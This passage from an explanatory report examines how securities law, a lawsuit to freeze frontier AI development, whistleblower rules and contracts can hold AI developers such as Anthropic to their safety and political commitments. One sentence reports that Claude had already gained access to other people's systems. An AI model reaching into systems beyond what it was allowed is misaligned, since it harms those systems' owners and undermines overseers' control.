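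According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's offering was about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the prospectus had contained a false statement about the company's safeguards, and its exposure had lowered the share price to $63, Anthropic could owe as much as $19.6 billion. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Several things reduce the company's actual legal exposure. Courts usually treat vague optimism as sales talk, so a lawsuit over Anthropic's claim that its culture makes capability and safety "mutually reinforcing" would probably fail. The company also told investors that it would keep testing models before release but couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would work. A buyer might sue if the company secretly stopped testing, but not merely because a test missed something. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. That may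 be hard for people who bought on the open market, because Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

The warnings also protect the company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that they take up nearly a third of the filing. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to other people's systems when Claude had already done so, although the company had announced this in July, so investors could have known.

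Securities law protects investors' money, and what is good for investors may not be good for the public. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety and presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do. But soon after the listing, Anthropic paused some releases on its own. There is no public evidence that it had decided to do this when it sold the shares. If it had, buyers could have argued that it should have told them, so securities law can penalise a company for concealing a precaution as well as a danger.

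A senator has no comparable protection. Lying to a formal congressional investigation can be a crime, but the law on false statements doesn't cover much of what lobbyists tell individual members. Legislators can still check a company's claims against its prospectus. If the company has told investors one thing about its models and a congressional office another, the version for investors is probably more reliable, because a false statement there could cost the company billions of dollars.

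### The suit to freeze development

Four advocacy groups have also used such a filing in a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that their complaint cites a filing Anthropic made two days earlier, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

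The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They want the court to stop all five from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the order would also prohibit work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

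Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The rest of their case will be harder to prove. The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, but it doesn't show that every more capable model will cause such damage. A judge would also have to define "more capable", and might well prefer to leave such a large decision to the legislature.

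Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* emphasises that the suit is a request and that nothing has changed for the companies' customers. No ruling had been reported by the end of November. If the groups won, Anthropic and OpenAI would get some of what they say they need in order to stop, since their largest American rivals would have to stop too. The companies also wouldn't have to make the kind of private agreement that the subscribers in the competition case object to. But the order wouldn't bind developers in China.

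### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person who knows that a company is saying different things in public and in private. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Other employees in California are protected if they report suspected breaches of almost any law. A member of Anthropic's policy team who learned that its lobbyists were quietly opposing a rule it publicly supported would have much less protection, because such lobbying is usually legal.

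Anthropic's stock market listing also helps here. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. An employee who thinks the company has deceived investors about its safeguards therefore now has better protection, and more to gain from reporting it, than one who thinks the company has deceived a senator about the same safeguards.

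Company policies could cover what the law leaves out. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, after the row over its departing employees' shares. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that none of the other companies it assessed had published theirs in full. Outsiders can learn from a published policy who receives complaints, whether staff may take them outside the company, and whether they can complain about lobbying and sales as well as safety. Outsiders could also judge OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers more easily if they could see exactly what its rules allowed staff to tell evaluators.

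### Promises that somebody else can enforce

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by editing its own policy. An earlier promise was to define one safety level before reaching the level below. When a journalist asked about it, a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company disclosed dropping this earlier promise in a linked document but not in its main list of changes. By contrast, if Anthropic promises in a contract with a bank not to train on the bank's data, it can't withdraw that promise without the bank's agreement while the contract lasts, and the bank can sue if Anthropic breaks it.

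Contracts protect the public only when one of the parties wants to enforce them. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed to delete the limit on mass surveillance, and the Americans it protected would have had no say. A promise in a company's charter is more durable because changing it normally takes a vote of the board and the shareholders, but Anthropic's founders have most of the general votes.

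Officials can hold a company to its word if they have some power over it. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions before it reorganised. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* had urged California's attorney general to investigate it on those grounds. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has had the same opportunity.

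The FTC can turn a broken promise into a legal duty. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. By contrast, ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump said the White House accord was "morally" binding.

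Copyright holders can sue a company whether or not it has promised anything. Authors who thought $3,000 a book was too little didn't have to accept Anthropic's settlement. Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'* reports that the journalist John Carreyrou and others filed a separate suit against Anthropic and five other companies, pointing out that the sum was 2 per cent of the legal maximum.

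Anthropic has argued that its safety promises need to be flexible because the science is uncertain and its rivals may not take the same precautions. That argument is much weaker for political and commercial promises. A company doesn't need to know how dangerous its next model will be before promising to publish its draft bills within a month, or to give customers 60 days' notice before cutting them off. It could put the notice period in its contracts. It could also sign an agreement about its lobbying disclosures with an attorney general, whose consent it would then need to change them.

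Until developers or legislators do something of this kind, checks on political and commercial conduct remain uneven:

| Conduct | What can be checked today | By whom | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Spending, topics and public endorsements | Anyone | Private positions and unpublished drafts |
| Election spending | Gifts to super PACs | Anyone | Many gifts to non-profits, and what donors expect in return |
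| Treatment of customers | Contract terms; marketing compared with internal records | Customers, the FTC, attorneys general | Future terms, and hidden changes to models |
| Dealings with rivals | Agreements and partnerships | Competition authorities and courts | Motives for refusing to supply a rival |
| Statements to investors | Factual claims in the prospectus and later reports | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Vague claims about culture and intentions |
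| Treatment of staff who object | Published policies and cases of retaliation | Employees, courts, some regulators | Complaints about conduct that is legal |
| Voluntary policies | Published changes to the text | Anyone | Whether the company will keep the promise |
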